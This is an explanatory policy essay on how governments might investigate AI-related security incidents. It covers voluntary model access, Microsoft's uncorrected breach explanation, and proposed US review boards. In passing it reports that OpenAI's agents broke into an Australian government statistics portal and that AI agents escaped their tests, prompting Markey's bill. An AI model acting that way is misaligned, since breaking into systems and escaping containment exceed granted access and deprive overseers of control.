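Supporters of regulation still wanted a law more than two months later. At a House hearing on 2 December, Morgan Plummer of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to guarantee independent evaluators the access they need (Johnson, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, 2026). A company can change its own promise whenever keeping it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic had already narrowed its standard on insiders shortly before the company first had to meet it.

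The federal government's access to models is voluntary too. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities up to 30 days before release. The National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the order forbids a mandatory licensing scheme. Testing these models might reveal what they could do to other people's computers, but it doesn't check the security of the company that runs them.

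### Whether anyone could have forced a correction

Microsoft told the review board that it had no evidence for a central part of its post explaining the key theft, but left the post online for months afterward. California's SB 53 prohibits materially false statements only about catastrophic risk and the developer's own safety framework, and it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Microsoft apparently believed the post when it was published, and it was about email, so a similar post by an AI company would probably be legal.

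The EU AI Office can fine a developer for giving it misleading information in reply to a request. Under the code of practice, developers must also update the office on an unresolved serious incident at least every four weeks. The regulator would therefore hear about such a mistake fairly quickly, while customers might keep reading the old version. NIS2 comes closest to solving this problem, because it lets an authority inform the public about a significant incident, or order the company to do so, when disclosure is in the public interest. However, the authority doesn't have to use that power, and the law sets no deadline for correcting a blog post.

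A subpoena would not have changed the outcome in Microsoft's case, because the board already knew that the company's explanation was unsupported. When the board asked about the delay, Microsoft cited privileged legal advice, which a subpoena normally cannot obtain. The board needed a rule with a deadline, or the willingness to publish a short warning before it finished its review.

Such a rule could simply give a company, say, ten days to mark an important public claim about a breach as doubtful after discovering it has no evidence for it. The main objection is that companies would publish less in the first days, when customers most need to know which keys to replace. Fireworks' first bulletin was incomplete, but the company published it within three days. The rule could exempt claims labelled as provisional, provided the company updates them.

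Providers can also be slow to notify those affected. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency. OpenAI learned of this in August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company did not tell his government until 10 September, when it emailed a general inbox, according to BBC reporting that Johnson cites.

### Proposals for a new review board

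Two bills in Congress would create a successor to the review board and include AI in its remit. Under Senator Ed Markey's bill, introduced in September 2026, the president would appoint five members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation. No more than three could belong to one party. The board would have its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic specialists, and could subpoena witnesses. It would also study hacks that were narrowly averted.

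Markey wrote the bill in response to AI agents that escaped their tests, and it mainly covers agent-led hacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. That definition would exclude a human group that stole a provider's signing key, as Storm-0558 did, and the thieves at Fireworks. The board could perhaps examine such cases under its second task, which is to study systemic weaknesses in the AI supply chain.

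The ROOT CAUSE Act, which Republican Morgan Luttrell and Democrat Ritchie Torres introduced in November, has a wider scope. Its board could review any significant cyber incident, including a breach like Microsoft's or one involving AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* mentions rules on access to information but no subpoena power. The board would sit inside the cybersecurity agency CISA and need a majority vote to open each case. It would have to choose cases by published criteria, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Neither board could assign liability.

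Under Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would write best practices, including ways for AI companies to assess the risk from their own staff, but would not investigate breaches. A separate database would collect incidents that companies report voluntarily. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency each frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The government could then test the model thoroughly, but it would also hold a second copy of the weights that somebody could steal.

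Other proposals would require audits. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a bipartisan House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would make developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue hire a licensed outside organisation to audit their compliance with the draft's transparency rules. That threshold would again exclude many hosts.

### Arguments for and against

The case for compulsory inspection rests on how companies behave after a breach. Tarah Wheeler, who runs a security company, told the Senate in 2024 that a lawyer had once told her to "shut up" while she was trying to stop data from leaking. She said the real answers are often about three layers below what companies give the board. Companies' own reports can also disappear from the web when they stop being useful to the company.

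John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents 80 technology companies, warned that subpoenas would turn CISA from a partner into an adversary, and that companies might then share less with it in ordinary times. He also wanted Congress to wait for the rules of a 2022 law that will require critical infrastructure operators to report incidents. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, compared such reports to the labels on folders and said a board would read what is inside.

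Herr has the stronger argument, because a short incident notice can't explain why a seven-year-old key still worked. The review of Microsoft showed that a board can learn a great deal without a subpoena, but Microsoft chose to cooperate. A subpoena is useful mainly against companies that refuse, and perhaps as a reason for others to be forthcoming.

**Secrecy.** Miller's members wanted everything they hand over to be kept out of public records requests, lawsuits and enforcement. Engineers do speak more freely when their words can't be used against the company in court. But this protection would hurt customers who lost data if it made the best evidence of negligence unusable in court. One possible compromise comes from aviation, where the investigating board publishes detailed facts but courts can't use its conclusions about the cause. Wheeler would also keep classified material out of the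 investigations, because small businesses need findings they can read.

A full-time agency costs more than a panel of volunteers, and Senator Maggie Hassan counted at least 14 government bodies that already conduct some kind of cyber review. Miller said that the board's second report, on the hacking group Lapsus$, largely repeated advice others had given, which is a good reason to choose cases carefully. A board could not investigate all 14 platforms that reported intrusions in autumn 2026, but one detailed study of how a host stores customers' keys might help the customers of every other host.

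The witnesses also proposed different ways to avoid **conflicts of interest**. Wheeler opposed subpoena power for the old board, whose members all had other jobs, because companies could have used it against competitors. She supported it for an independent agency. Herr thought a board with no possible conflicts would be too remote from the technology to understand it, and proposed a core of full-time members with substitutes for anyone who has to step aside. Herr's approach seems right for AI, where many of the people who understand the largest systems work for a few companies. Warner's bill would seat some of these people on its board but require them to disclose their financial ties. It would also remove anyone who breaks the conflict rules.

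A board's recommendations can also be ignored. Senator Richard Blumenthal complained that this happens to many of the NTSB's recommendations. The aviation regulator must at least consider them, as Herr pointed out, but no single American regulator could do the same with recommendations about AI hosts.

Some Republicans doubt that new rules are necessary. At the December hearing, Representative Eric Burlison said that a regulation might take two or three years to write and be out of date by the time it took effect. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit, argued that people had designed the test environments and issued the credentials in the recent incidents, so existing law could hold them responsible. He wanted agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission to act against deceptive claims. Such action might work against a provider that misleads its customers about security,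 but the agency would first have to discover that the claim was false.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats' plans include oversight of how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A new cross-party caucus in the House also plans to assess the causes of AI failures through its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies, so it would depend on goodwill as much as the old board did. President Trump can still veto any bill, and his June order rejected mandatory licensing. The ROOT CAUSE Act may have the best chance of passing, since it has sponsors from both parties and gives its board no power to regulate.
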